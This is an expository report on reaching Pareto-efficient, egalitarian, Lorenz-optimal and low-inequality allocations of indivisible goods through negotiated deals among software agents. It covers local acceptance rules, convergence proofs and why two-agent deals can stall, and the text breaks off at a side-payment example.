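# Reaching Pareto-efficient and egalitarian allocations of indivisible goods through two-agent and many-agent deals

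## Allocations, deals and the standards for judging them

Multiagent resource allocation is the study of how agents with their own preferences divide a stock of goods. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs acting for either. One branch of the subject deals with indivisible goods, such as an office or a satellite image, and with groups that have no central authority to distribute them. The agents begin with some allocation and change it through a sequence of deals, each of which its parties must accept. Researchers want to know whether the agents reach an allocation that is good for the group by some stated standard, or run out of acceptable deals well before that. The outcome depends heavily on whether a deal may involve only two agents or many.

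Endriss, Maudet and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Resource Allocation in Egalitarian Agent Societies* with a university department before the start of term, where a software agent negotiates for each lecturer. The goods include offices and tutorial helpers, as well as courses and administrative duties, which count as goods with negative value. A helper's value to a lecturer depends on the size of the lecturer's class. The head of department would like the least happy lecturer to be as happy as possible, and would rather not settle every detail herself.

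### The model

The standard model, as stated by Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, has a finite set of at least two agents and a finite set of goods. An allocation $A$ gives each agent $i$ a bundle $A(i)$, with every good in exactly one bundle. With $n$ agents and $m$ goods there are $n^m$ allocations, so three agents and two goods have nine. Because the number of allocations is always finite, a process that strictly improves something at every step and never undoes the improvement has to stop.

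Each agent has a utility function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every bundle, not just to each good, so a tutorial helper can be worth more alongside a large class. The usual shorthand $u_i(A)$ for $u_i(A(i))$ assumes that an agent's utility depends only on what that agent holds, not on what the others have. In economic terms, the model has no externalities.

Every allocation therefore produces a list of $n$ numbers, one for each agent. Such a list is a feasible utility vector, and the agents can reach no others. (With money or cake one can usually shave a little off one share and add it to another. Here there are gaps between the feasible vectors, and those gaps cause much of the trouble for gradual equalising.)

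A deal is a pair of allocations $(A, A')$ with $A \neq A'$. It applies only when the agents are at $A$, and it takes them to $A'$, which specifies where every good ends up. A deal involves exactly those agents whose bundles change. The definition does not restrict who gives what in return for what, so if agent a hands a good to b on condition that c hands one to a, this is a single deal as long as both transfers happen together.

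The kinds of deal in the literature differ in how many goods move and among how many agents:

| Deal | What moves | Agents involved |
|---|---|---|
| One-item transfer (the literature's "1-deal") | One good passes from one agent to another | 2 |
| Cluster deal | One agent passes a set of goods to another | 2 |
| Swap | Two agents exchange one good each | 2 |
| Cyclic deal | Each agent in a ring passes a good to the next, all at the same time | 3 or more (a ring of two is a swap) |
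| Multiagent deal | Each agent passes at most one good to each of the others | Any number |
| Unrestricted deal ("combined deal") | Any goods, among any agents | Any number |

A two-agent deal changes exactly two bundles, however many goods move. Transfers, clusters and swaps are all two-agent deals, but so are others, such as a trade of three goods for two. Restricting deals to pairs of agents is natural, but Endriss and colleagues mention the class as a whole only in a footnote, as one that would also be of interest. A deal that changes three or more bundles is a coalitional deal.

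Some deals among several agents consist of two separate deals done side by side. Suppose agent 1 gives a good to agent 2 while agent 3 gives another to agent 4. The two halves have no agent in common, so either could go ahead without the other. Such a deal is called independently decomposable. Any claim that large deals are necessary has to exclude these deals, because a sequence of smaller ones reaches the same allocation. Earlier statements of the main necessity result omitted this condition, and Endriss and colleagues corrected them.

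### Kinds of preference

With no restriction at all, a utility function can be any list of $2^m$ numbers. Most of the positive results need something tamer. A utility function is monotonic if adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value. It is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it:

$$u_i(R) = \sum_{r \in R} u_i(\{r\}).$$

Additivity rules out synergy, as between a left and a right shoe, and it equally rules out redundancy, as between two umbrellas.

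A 0-1 utility function is additive and gives each single good the value 0 or 1, so an agent's utility is the number of needed goods that it holds. A dichotomous utility function, which is easily confused with this, gives each whole bundle the value 0 or 1. For example, a courier who needs both a van and its key has utility 1 for any bundle containing both and 0 for any other. No 0-1 function can represent this, because under additivity a pair worth 1 must contain a good worth 1 by itself, and the courier has no use for either good alone. Conversely, an agent with 0-1 utilities who needs six goods can have any whole-number utility from 0 to 6, which no dichotomous function allows. The classes overlap only for an agent who needs at most one good. One-item transfers can achieve a lot with 0-1 utilities, whereas dichotomous utilities can require deals of any complexity.

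Terminology varies between papers. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) uses "dichotomous" for valuations in which each further good adds 0 or 1 to the value of an agent's bundle. "Additive dichotomous" in that literature means the same as "0-1" here.

### What makes an allocation good

The least contested standard is Pareto optimality. A deal is Pareto-improving if it makes at least one agent better off and no agent worse off, and an allocation is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto-improving deal is possible from it. This standard is fairly weak, since an allocation in which one agent holds everything is Pareto-optimal if any redistribution would make that agent worse off.

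Total utility, which the literature calls utilitarian social welfare, is the plain sum

$$sw_u(A) = \sum_i u_i(A),$$

and egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent,

$$sw_e(A) = \min_i u_i(A).$$

Egalitarian welfare is a coarse standard because it depends only on the lowest utility. Finer standards use the ordered utility vector $\vec{u}(A)$, which lists the utilities from lowest to highest. Under leximin, the better of two allocations is the one with the higher entry at the first position where their ordered vectors differ. Every leximin-maximal allocation also has the highest possible egalitarian welfare, but an allocation with the highest egalitarian welfare need not be leximin-maximal.

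Lorenz dominance uses the same ordered vectors and adds them up as it goes. An allocation $A'$ Lorenz dominates $A$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \vec{u}_i(A) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \vec{u}_i(A') \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n,$$

with strict inequality for at least one $k$. At $k=1$ the sum is egalitarian welfare and at $k=n$ it is total utility, so a Lorenz improvement can lower neither. An allocation is Lorenz-optimal if no feasible allocation Lorenz dominates it.

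Endriss and Maudet point out in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* that every Pareto-improving deal is also a Lorenz improvement, because it lowers no entry of the ordered vector and raises the total. A Lorenz-optimal allocation must therefore be Pareto-optimal. Every Lorenz improvement is also a leximin improvement. If $A'$ Lorenz dominates $A$, the sums of their ordered vectors are equal before the first position where the vectors differ, so $A'$ must have the higher entry at that position. Every leximin-maximal allocation is therefore Lorenz-optimal. Leximin ranks or ties any two allocations, but Lorenz dominance is incomplete, since in many pairs neither allocation dominates the other.

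### A worked example

Endriss and colleagues illustrate the standards with three agents and two goods, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The empty bundle is worth 0 to everyone, and the other utilities are as follows.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ only | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| $r_2$ only | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| both | 8 | 17 | 7 |

All three functions are monotonic, but only agent 1's is additive. For agent 2 the goods are worth far more together than apart (17 against 4 + 2), and for agent 3 slightly less (7 against 2 + 6). The example is small enough to list every allocation:

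| $r_1$ goes to | $r_2$ goes to | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Ordered vector | Sums for the worst-off one, two, three | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (0, 17, 0) | (0, 0, 17) | 0, 0, 17 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | (5, 0, 6) | (0, 5, 6) | 0, 5, 11 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 6) | 0, 4, 10 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | (8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 8) | 0, 0, 8 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 4) | 0, 3, 7 | yes |
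| 1 | 2 | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 5) | 0, 2, 7 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 7) | 0, 0, 7 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 3) | 0, 2, 5 | no |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 0, 2, 4 | no |

With two goods and three agents, at least one agent always receives nothing. Egalitarian welfare is therefore 0 in all nine allocations and cannot be used to rank them. Pareto optimality is only slightly more selective, since it excludes just two.

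Endriss and colleagues highlight the vectors (0, 0, 17), (0, 2, 5) and (0, 3, 4). The first comes from giving both goods to agent 2, and no allocation has a higher total. Leximin ranks it below (0, 2, 5), because the first entries tie at 0 and its second entry is 0 rather than 2. The Lorenz standard ranks neither above the other, because (0, 2, 5) has a higher sum for the two worst-off agents (2 versus 0) but a lower total (7 versus 17).

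Starting from (0, 2, 5), a swap between agents 1 and 2 takes agent 1 from 5 to 3 and agent 2 from 2 to 4, which gives (0, 3, 4). The total is still 7 and the two worst-off agents together now have 3, up from 2, so the swap is a Lorenz improvement. It is not a Pareto improvement, because agent 1 loses. Economists call this a Pigou-Dalton transfer, a two-agent deal that keeps the pair's total unchanged and strictly shrinks the gap between them.

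The swap does not lead to a Lorenz optimum, because (0, 5, 6) beats (0, 3, 4) on every sum that can differ. To get there from (0, 3, 4), agent 2 gives $r_1$ to agent 1 and agent 1 gives $r_2$ to agent 3, either in one coalitional deal or in two successive one-item transfers. Each transfer is also a Lorenz improvement, but it leaves the giver with nothing, so the giver might not accept it.

Pareto optimality needs much less information than the other standards, because it uses only each agent's own ranking of bundles. The others all compare or add the utilities of different agents, so they depend on the units. If we divide all of agent 3's utilities in the example by ten, agent 3 ranks the bundles exactly as before, and the same seven allocations are Pareto-optimal. But the leximin-maximal allocation changes from the one in which agents 1 and 3 hold a good each to the one that the swap produced.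 Anyone who applies an egalitarian standard has to assume that the numbers mean the same thing for different agents.

### Lorenz-optimal and Lorenz-dominating

Two of the nine allocations are Lorenz-optimal, those with vectors (0, 0, 17) and (0, 5, 6). Such allocations always exist when the number of allocations is finite. Neither of these two dominates the other, so this example has no Lorenz-dominating allocation, meaning one that is at least as good in the Lorenz order as every other.

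*Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* proves that a Lorenz-dominating allocation, if it exists, maximises total utility, is leximin-maximal, and maximises the product of the agents' utilities. Such an allocation meets both the utilitarian and the egalitarian standard, so none can exist where the two conflict. They conflict in the example, where the highest total utility is 17 and the leximin-maximal allocation has a total of 11.

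A Lorenz-dominating allocation always exists when agents have matroid-rank valuations. Under these valuations, each additional good adds 0 or 1 to the value of a bundle, and a good never adds more to a bundle than to any subset of it. The 0-1 utilities are a special case. In *Yankee Swap*, Viswanathan and Zick (2022) gave a simple algorithm that computes such an allocation and proved that it was faster than all the algorithms known at the time. For general utilities, a Lorenz-dominating allocation may not exist, so the most one can require is that the allocation be Lorenz-optimal.

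### Where the question came from

The framework grew out of work on sharing tasks among computers. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a network of processors without central control. A node with a task to assign announces it, suitable idle nodes bid, and the announcing node awards the contract. In one simulation, the tasks were to gather sensor data for a map of vehicle traffic. Sensor nodes bid to the nearest node that could process their signals, and that node chose a good mix of sensors to cover its area. Every contract was between two nodes and concerned one task, so it was a one-item transfer in this report's terms.

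Smith wanted to balance the computing load and keep a search focused. In 1998, Tuomas Sandholm asked whether agents who keep recontracting tasks in this way end up with the cheapest assignment overall. They may not if they trade one task at a time. Sandholm distinguished cluster contracts, swaps and multiagent contracts, and found that each kind can improve some assignments that the others cannot. Only unrestricted contracts can improve every assignment that is not already optimal. Sandholm let agents pay one another and judged assignments by their total cost.

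Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003), in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources*, extended the analysis from tasks to goods and added a version without money. They did so because an agent may prefer one bundle to another without being able to put a price on either, and because Sandholm's result implicitly assumes that agents have enough money for any payment a beneficial deal might require, which is often unrealistic. In their single-good example, agent 1 holds a good that agent 2 values more. Handing it over would raise total utility, but without payment agent 1 has no reason to agree. Since deals without payments can't be guaranteed to maximise total utility in general, the target becomes Pareto optimality.

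The work on egalitarian agent societies, also from 2003, used a different standard, the utility of the worst-off agent. Endriss and Maudet added Lorenz optimality as a compromise between that and total utility, and the 2006 article brought these results together. Endriss and Maudet call the programme welfare engineering. It involves choosing a standard that suits the application, then designing a rule by which agents can decide for themselves whether to accept a deal, so that the group as a whole meets the standard.

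Which standard suits which application is partly a moral question. Endriss and Maudet borrow John Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would choose to protect the worst-off. Others reply that a rational chooser would maximise expected utility, which favours the highest total utility. The exercise is very abstract for human societies, but people about to send a software agent to negotiate for them are in a similar position, since they must accept the outcome in advance. Endriss and Maudet's examples seem sensible. The joint owners of an earth observation satellite should each get a fair share of its use, while internet traders who owe each other nothing can hardly expect more than Pareto optimality.

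### Why deals, and what the model leaves out

Alternatively, everyone can report their preferences to a central body, which computes the best allocation. Combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name prices for whole bundles, work this way. If bidders bid their true values and everything is sold, the allocation with the highest revenue also has the highest total utility. These auctions need only simple communication, and good algorithms exist for them, even though finding the best allocation is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly).

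Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2005), in the longer report version of *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, nevertheless give two arguments for studying deals. First, there may be no agent whom the others trust to act as auctioneer, or none with enough computing power. Second, a central method tends to produce no usable allocation until it finishes, whereas a sequence of deals can stop early and still leave the group better off than it was. The second argument is somewhat overstated, since many optimisation programs can also return the best solution found so far when time runs out. The first seems stronger. A simpler reason is that in many settings the goods already have owners, who can refuse a reallocation.

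The model is deliberately simple, as Endriss and colleagues acknowledge. Trading goods uses up no resources. Utilities stay fixed during the negotiation, although in practice an agent might discover partway through that it no longer needs a good. No agents join or leave, because comparing the welfare of different populations would raise further problems.

Two other omissions are more serious. First, the model leaves out strategic bargaining. It assumes that a deal goes ahead if the parties would gain from it, but an agent that hides its interest in the hope of better terms may prevent a deal that both sides wanted. Second, the model does not count the effort of finding deals. The guarantees hold only if the agents notice an acceptable deal whenever one exists, and from any allocation there are $n^m - 1$ deals to consider. For ten agents and twenty goods, that is almost $10^{20}$ deals at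 every step.

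## How local acceptance rules lead to an optimum

These guarantees all rest on one argument. The agents follow a fixed rule about which deals to accept. Suppose every acceptable deal strictly raises some measure of how good the allocation is. Then the agents can never return to an allocation they have left, and because there are only finitely many allocations, they must eventually run out of acceptable deals. If every non-optimal allocation also has at least one acceptable deal leading out of it, the allocation where they run out must be optimal.

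*Minimising inequality in multiagent resource allocation* (Schneckenburger, Dorn and Endriss, 2022) illustrates with two extreme cases that either condition is easy to meet alone. If the agents may accept any deal, they always have one available, but they can trade the same two goods back and forth forever. If they may accept only the deal that leads straight to the best allocation, they are certain to reach it, but somebody has to compute that allocation first, which leaves nothing to negotiate.

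A useful rule should also let the parties decide for themselves, without asking the rest of the group. Endriss and colleagues call a rule local if the verdict on a deal from $A$ to $A'$ depends only on the set

$$\{(i, u_i(A), u_i(A')) : A(i) \neq A'(i)\},$$

that is, on who the parties are and what utility each has before and after the deal. A local rule may still require the parties to tell one another their utilities. Under a stricter kind of rule, which Endriss and colleagues call personal, each agent considers only its own utility. Selfish agents would follow a rule like that, but it is too narrow for most egalitarian purposes.

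### Deals with side payments

Suppose first that the agents have money. A payment function $p$ states how much each agent pays, with a negative number for an agent that receives money, and the payments add up to zero. A deal is individually rational if some payment function leaves every party strictly better off:

$$u_i(A') - u_i(A) > p(i).$$

Agents outside the deal may simply pay and receive nothing.

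Such payments exist exactly when the deal raises total utility. Endriss and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If suitable payments exist, adding up the inequalities for all agents gives the change in total utility on the left and zero on the right, so the total must rise. Conversely, suppose the total rises by $S > 0$. Let each of the $n$ agents pay its own gain minus an equal share of the surplus:

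$$p(i) = u_i(A') - u_i(A) - \frac{S}{n}.$$

Suppose a deal raises the agents' total value by $S > 0$. If each of the $n$ agents pays its own change in value minus $S/n$, receiving money when this amount is negative, the payments add up to $S - S = 0$ and every agent ends up better off by $S/n$. For example, if agent 1 holds a good worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2, then selling the good to agent 2 gives $S = 3$. Agent 2 pays 5.5 for the good, and both gain 1.5.

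The formula also gives a share of the surplus to agents not involved in the deal. This is unnecessary, since the parties could divide all of $S$ among themselves. Either way, whether the deal is acceptable depends only on the parties' utilities, so the rule is local.

Any sequence of individually rational deals ends at an allocation with maximal total utility. Each such deal raises total utility, so the process must stop. It cannot stop at an allocation with less than the maximum total, because a deal leading straight to an allocation with a higher total would still be individually rational. Sandholm proved essentially the same result for tasks in 1998.

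Endriss and colleagues note that an agent may have to pay almost the full difference between what its final bundle and its initial bundle are worth to it. It can need even more money along the way, for instance to buy a bundle that it later resells. Sandholm also allowed infinite costs for tasks an agent cannot carry out. If goods could likewise have infinite utility, the theorem would hold only for agents with unlimited money.

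### Pareto-improving deals without money

Without money, the parties have to accept or reject a deal as it stands. Under the Pareto-improving rule, they accept it if nobody loses and at least one of them gains. Every such deal raises total utility, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation. If an allocation is not Pareto-optimal, then by definition a Pareto-improving deal is still available. Any sequence of Pareto-improving deals therefore ends at a Pareto-optimal allocation.

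The proof uses total utility only to show that the process stops. The final total may be far below the maximum. In the example with the single good, agent 1 keeps the good and the total stays at 4.

Both halves of the rule are necessary. Suppose every party had to gain strictly, and agent 1 held a good that was useless to it but valuable to agent 2, who had nothing to offer in return. A token payment would let both gain, but without money the strict rule would block the gift and leave the agents at an allocation that was not Pareto-optimal. If nobody had to gain, two agents indifferent between two goods could keep swapping them for ever. Endriss and colleagues suggest that the agent who gains could propose the deal, because even a cooperative agent has little reason to propose something that brings it nothing. Each agent can then apply the rule by considering only its own utility.

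The final allocation depends on the order of the deals. If agent 1 holds a good it has no use for, and agents 2 and 3 both want it, either of them may get it, and whoever does will keep it. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. With side payments, however, any sequence of deals leads to the same total utility.

### Equitable deals and the detour through leximin

If the aim is to help the worst-off agent, some agents will have to accept losses. An equitable deal, in the sense of Endriss and colleagues, raises the lowest utility among the parties:

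$$\min_{i \text{ in the deal}} u_i(A) < \min_{i \text{ in the deal}} u_i(A').$$

Every Pigou-Dalton transfer is equitable because it raises the poorer agent's utility. But an equitable deal can also involve more than two agents, change total utility, or widen the gap between two agents if the richer one gains more.

The following example has three agents and two goods. Endriss and colleagues describe $r_1$ as a moderate sum of money and $r_2$ as a book on how to avoid taxes. Agent 1 is poor and owes no taxes. The other two agents are comfortable whatever happens.

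| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| $r_1$ only | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| $r_2$ only | 0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| both | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

At the start, agent 3 holds both goods, and the utilities are (0, 6, 9.5). If agent 3 gives the money to agent 1, they become (5, 6, 8.5). This deal is equitable and raises egalitarian welfare from 0 to 5, the highest level possible here. Agent 3 can then give the book to agent 2, which changes the utilities to (5, 6.5, 8). This deal is also equitable, because the lower of the two parties' utilities rises from 6 to 6.5. But egalitarian welfare stays at 5, because agent 1, the worst-off agent, is not involved in the deal.

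So egalitarian welfare cannot be the measure that every acceptable deal raises. A different local rule would not help. Suppose agent 1 had a utility of 7 instead of 5 when agent 3 handed over the book. The deal would then raise the lowest utility in the group from 6 to 6.5. Agents 2 and 3 would have the same utilities as in the original case, so a local rule must either accept the deal in both cases or reject it in both, although the deal raises the lowest utility in only one.

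The proof gets round this by using leximin to measure progress and egalitarian welfare only to define the goal. It has two steps.

1. *Every equitable deal is a leximin improvement.* Let $\alpha$ be the lowest utility among the parties before the deal. Agents with less than $\alpha$ are not parties, so nothing changes for them. All the parties end up above $\alpha$, and at least one of them started exactly there. The ordered utility vector therefore keeps the same entries below $\alpha$ and has fewer entries equal to $\alpha$. At the first position where the old and new vectors differ, the new one has the higher entry.
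2. *Every deal that raises egalitarian welfare is equitable.* If the lowest utility in the whole group rises, each of the worst-off agents must have gained and so must be a party. The lowest utility among the parties was therefore the lowest in the group, and afterwards it is at least as high as the new group minimum.

The agents must eventually run out of equitable deals (first step), but an equitable deal remains whenever egalitarian welfare could still be higher (second step). Any sequence of equitable deals therefore ends in an allocation with maximal egalitarian welfare.

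Because the goal and the measure of progress differ, the agents may keep making deals after they have reached the goal, and they have no local way of telling that they could stop, as the book shows. Endriss and colleagues consider a rule that also requires the worst-off agent to take part in each deal, but all agents would have to announce their utility before each deal to identify that agent.

Equitable deals can also stop before reaching a Pareto-optimal allocation. Suppose two agents both have utility 0, and agent 1 holds a good that is worth nothing to it but 1 to agent 2. Giving the good to agent 2 would make agent 2 better off and leave agent 1 no worse off, but the deal is not equitable because the lower utility stays at 0. The theorem still holds, since egalitarian welfare cannot rise above 0 here.

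A different local rule avoids the waste and leads to a leximin-maximal allocation. The parties list their utilities from lowest to highest, before and after the deal, and accept the deal if the new list is better under leximin. In the example, (0, 0) becomes (0, 1), so the parties accept the gift. Endriss and colleagues mention this rule only in a footnote, but it seems clearly better when the parties already share their utilities.

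Both egalitarian rules are more demanding for agents than the rules with payments or for Pareto improvements. Agent 3, for example, loses utility in both of its deals above. Endriss and colleagues argue that an agent can be autonomous and still be bound by rules that it agreed to when it joined the group. This is reasonable for software whose owners have chosen to take part. But the rules depend on honest reports, and an agent that pretends to be worse off than it is may receive goods that should have gone to someone else.

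### Separability

Leximin allows a local rule, unlike egalitarian welfare, because it is separable. An ordering of utility vectors is separable if agents with the same utility in two vectors do not affect how those vectors are ranked. Formally, if $v$ is at least as good as $u$, then $v + w$ is at least as good as $u + w$ for every $w$ that is zero wherever $u$ and $v$ differ. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) also calls this property independence of non-concerned agents.

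Egalitarian welfare is not separable. It ranks the utility vectors (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) as equal because the minimum of both is 1. If the first agent's utility is 11 in both vectors instead, the minimums are 7 and 3, so the first vector ranks higher. The same problem affects any standard that depends only on the utility at one fixed rank, such as the median or the highest. Total utility and leximin are separable.

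An agent's utility changes only if its bundle does, so everyone whose utility changes is a party to the deal. With a separable ordering, the parties can therefore ignore everyone else and check whether the deal would be an improvement in a society consisting only of themselves. Any deal that passes this check is also an improvement for the whole society, so proving the convergence theorem requires no new ideas.

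The reverse does not hold, since a local rule need not match any ordering of utility vectors. Suppose three agents have utilities (0, 0, 5), and agent 2 would gain 1 from a good that is worthless to the others. Giving the good to agent 2 is an equitable deal if agent 3 holds it but not if agent 1 does, even though the utilities become (0, 1, 5) in both cases.

A local rule can also maximize the product of utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare. Ramezani and Endriss, in *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, define a Nash deal as one that raises the product of the parties' utilities, and prove that any sequence of Nash deals ends at an allocation with the highest product. They assume that all utilities are strictly positive. Since a deal doesn't change the utilities of the agents outside it, raising the parties' product then also raises the product for the whole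 group. If an agent outside the deal had utility 0, the group's product would be 0 whatever the parties did.

Lorenz dominance is separable too, though this is harder to see from the definition. It helps to restate it in terms of shortfalls. Choose any threshold $t$ and add up how far the agents fall below it:

$$\sum_i \max(t - u_i, 0).$$

One allocation is at least as good as another in the Lorenz order exactly when its total shortfall is no larger for every $t$. An agent whose utility stays the same adds the same amount to both totals, so it does not affect the comparison. The agents in a deal can therefore apply the Lorenz test to their own utilities alone. In the earlier swap from (0, 2, 5) to (0, 3, 4), the two traders could recognize a Lorenz improvement without knowing the third agent's utility.

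Any sequence of Lorenz-improving deals ends at a Lorenz-optimal allocation. Some equitable deals are not Lorenz-improving. For example, a deal that changes two agents' utilities from (1, 10) to (2, 3) is equitable because it raises the lower utility, but it is not Lorenz-improving because it reduces their total from 11 to 5.

### When the parties' own utilities are not enough

Some standards depend on how the parties compare with everyone else, and then local rules stop working. Schneckenburger and colleagues prove this for the Atkinson inequality index, in the version based on the product of utilities:

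$$I(A) = 1 - \frac{\sqrt[n]{\prod_i u_i(A)}}{\mu(A)},$$

where $\mu(A)$ is the average utility. The numerator is the geometric mean, which equals the average when all utilities are the same and is otherwise lower. The index is therefore 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 when utilities are very unequal.

In their example, agents 1 and 2 swap one good each, which raises agent 1 from 3 to 5 and agent 2 from 2 to 5. Agent 3 does not take part. Everything depends on how well off agent 3 is:

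| Agent 3's utility | Utilities before | Utilities after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (3, 2, 6) | (5, 5, 6) | 0.099 | 0.004 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 2) | (5, 5, 2) | 0.019 | 0.079 |

In the first scenario, the swap lets agents 1 and 2 nearly catch up with agent 3, and in the second it leaves agent 3 behind. Agents 1 and 2 cannot tell the scenarios apart from their own utilities, so no local rule can accept the swap only when it reduces inequality. They know that the swap will raise both the geometric mean and the average, but not which will rise proportionally more.

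Schneckenburger and colleagues repair this by telling the parties the current average $\mu(A)$. If they also know the number of agents $n$, they can work out the new average:

$$\mu(A') = \mu(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ in the deal}} \bigl(u_i(A') - u_i(A)\bigr).$$

An Atkinson deal should then be one that satisfies

$$\frac{\sqrt[n]{\prod_{i \text{ in the deal}} u_i(A)}}{\mu(A)} < \frac{\sqrt[n]{\prod_{i \text{ in the deal}} u_i(A')}}{\mu(A')}.$$

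With positive utilities, this condition holds exactly when the index falls. The definition printed in the 2022 article and in its conference version, *The Atkinson Inequality Index in Multiagent Resource Allocation* (Schneckenburger, Dorn and Endriss, 2017), has the opposite sign, which must be a slip. In the first scenario, the left side is about 0.496 and the right side 0.548, so the printed definition would rule out the swap that reduces inequality. In the second, they are about 0.779 and 0.731, so it would allow the swap that increases inequality. The convergence theorem is unaffected because its proof uses only the fact that Atkinson deals are those that lower the index. With the sign corrected, any sequence of these deals ends at an allocation with minimal inequality.

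Schneckenburger and colleagues call their rule semi-local and the relaxation very mild. The parties need only one figure about the group's utilities, but someone has to update it after every deal. The relaxation also doesn't make the standard separable. In another of their examples, four agents have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the index is 0.115. If agents 1 and 2 swap goods, both rise to 10, but the index rises to 0.346. If agents 3 and 4 swap instead, both rise to 10 and the index rises to 0.128. If both swaps happen together, all four agents have 10 and the index falls to 0. No other deal from the starting point lowers the index, so the agents have to carry out two unrelated swaps as a single deal. Under a separable standard such as total utility, this could never be necessary, because at least one of the two swaps would be an improvement by itself.

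Envy is another case where local rules fail, as Endriss and colleagues point out. An agent envies another if it would prefer the other's bundle to its own, so a deal can create envy in an agent outside it by giving one of the parties a more attractive bundle.

### What "any sequence" guarantees

The convergence theorems hold for any sequence of acceptable deals, so the agents can't trap themselves with an early deal and don't need to plan ahead or coordinate the order. Endriss and colleagues stress this in answer to an objection they raise themselves, that the theorems look almost empty because a single deal may move any number of goods among any number of agents and so could reach the best allocation in one step. In the example with the money and the book, agent 3 might first give the money to agent 2, which is an equitable deal but does nothing for agent 1. Agent 2 can still pass the money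 on to agent 1 in a later equitable deal, and acceptable deals will remain until that happens.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on the agents being able to make every kind of deal. To show that agents can leave a non-optimal allocation, the proofs treat the whole move to a better allocation as one deal, however large. The only acceptable deal left may therefore involve every agent and most of the goods, and Endriss and colleagues prove that almost any deal can be necessary for reaching an optimum. The agents also have to find the deal they need. Endriss notes that negotiation does not make the underlying problem any easier, because the difficulty reappears in long sequences of deals and in complicated deals.

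Locality is also less of an advantage as deals include more agents, because a local rule only spares the parties from consulting agents outside the deal. If a deal includes all the agents, the equitable rule requires everyone to reveal their utility. Endriss and colleagues wanted to avoid this when they decided against requiring the worst-off agent to take part in every deal.

The negotiation protocol can also keep agents from reaching an optimum. McBurney, Parsons and Wooldridge argued that self-interested agents who negotiate freely, under fair and open rules and without limits on time or processing, will reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Endriss and colleagues reply that the agents also need a language in which they can propose every possible deal, including those among more than two agents. If the protocol only allows offers between pairs of agents, they can't agree to a three-way exchange,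 however much time they have.

How much the agents have gained if they stop early depends on the rule. With side payments, every deal raises total utility, and under the Pareto-improving rule no agent is ever worse off than at the start. Equitable deals never lower egalitarian welfare, but they may not raise it for a long time. A group could make many such deals among its richer members and run out of time before helping the poorest.

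## Why two-agent deals can stop short of efficiency

Three agents with one good each can reach a point where no deal between two of them benefits both, although all three could do better. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have additive utilities and hold goods a, b and c, respectively. Each agent values its own good at 1, the next agent's good at 2 and the remaining good at 0, with agent 1 following agent 3.

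| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (holds a) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (holds b) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 3 (holds c) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agents start with utilities (1, 1, 1). Agents 1 and 2 have a and b between them, so they can make only three deals. If they swap, agent 1 rises to 2 but agent 2 falls to 0, because it has no use for a. If either agent takes both goods, the other falls to 0. The same is true of the other two pairs, because the ring is rotationally symmetric. No two-agent deal is Pareto-improving, so agents who trade only in pairs stay at the starting allocation. But if agent 2 gives b to agent 1, agent 3 gives c to agent 2 and agent 1 gives a to agent 3, all at the same time, then everyone gets its favourite good and the utilities rise to (2, 2, 2).

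The ring can be any length. Suppose each of $n$ agents values its own good at 1, the next agent's good at 2 and everything else at 0, and a group smaller than the whole ring looks for a Pareto-improving deal. At least one agent in the group has a successor outside it. The only good in the group that this agent values is its own, so it has to keep it. The agent just before it, if also in the group, therefore can't get the good it wants and has to keep its own too. The same reasoning applies all the way back, so nobody in the group can trade. *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026) uses this argument for agents who each own one object and receive one. In that setting, only two of the $n!$ possible allocations leave nobody worse off than at the start: the starting allocation and the full rotation. For ten agents, that is 2 out of 3,628,800. Allowing deals among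 three agents, or even nine, therefore wouldn't help much, because any fixed limit fails on a ring with one more agent.

The starting allocation is also perfectly equal, so there is no gap for a Pigou-Dalton transfer to shrink. The Atkinson index is 0 and would still be 0 after the rotation, so agents who care only about reducing inequality would turn down even the three-way deal and stay at half the utility they could have. The rotation is both an equitable deal and a Lorenz improvement, but no two-agent deal is either, because each one leaves one of the parties with nothing.

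Side payments change the picture. Suppose each agent buys the good it wants for 1.5:

| Step | Utility from goods | Money paid or received so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Agent 1 buys b from agent 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (−1.5, +1.5, 0) |
| Agent 2 buys c from agent 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (−1.5, 0, +1.5) |
| Agent 3 buys a from agent 1 | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |

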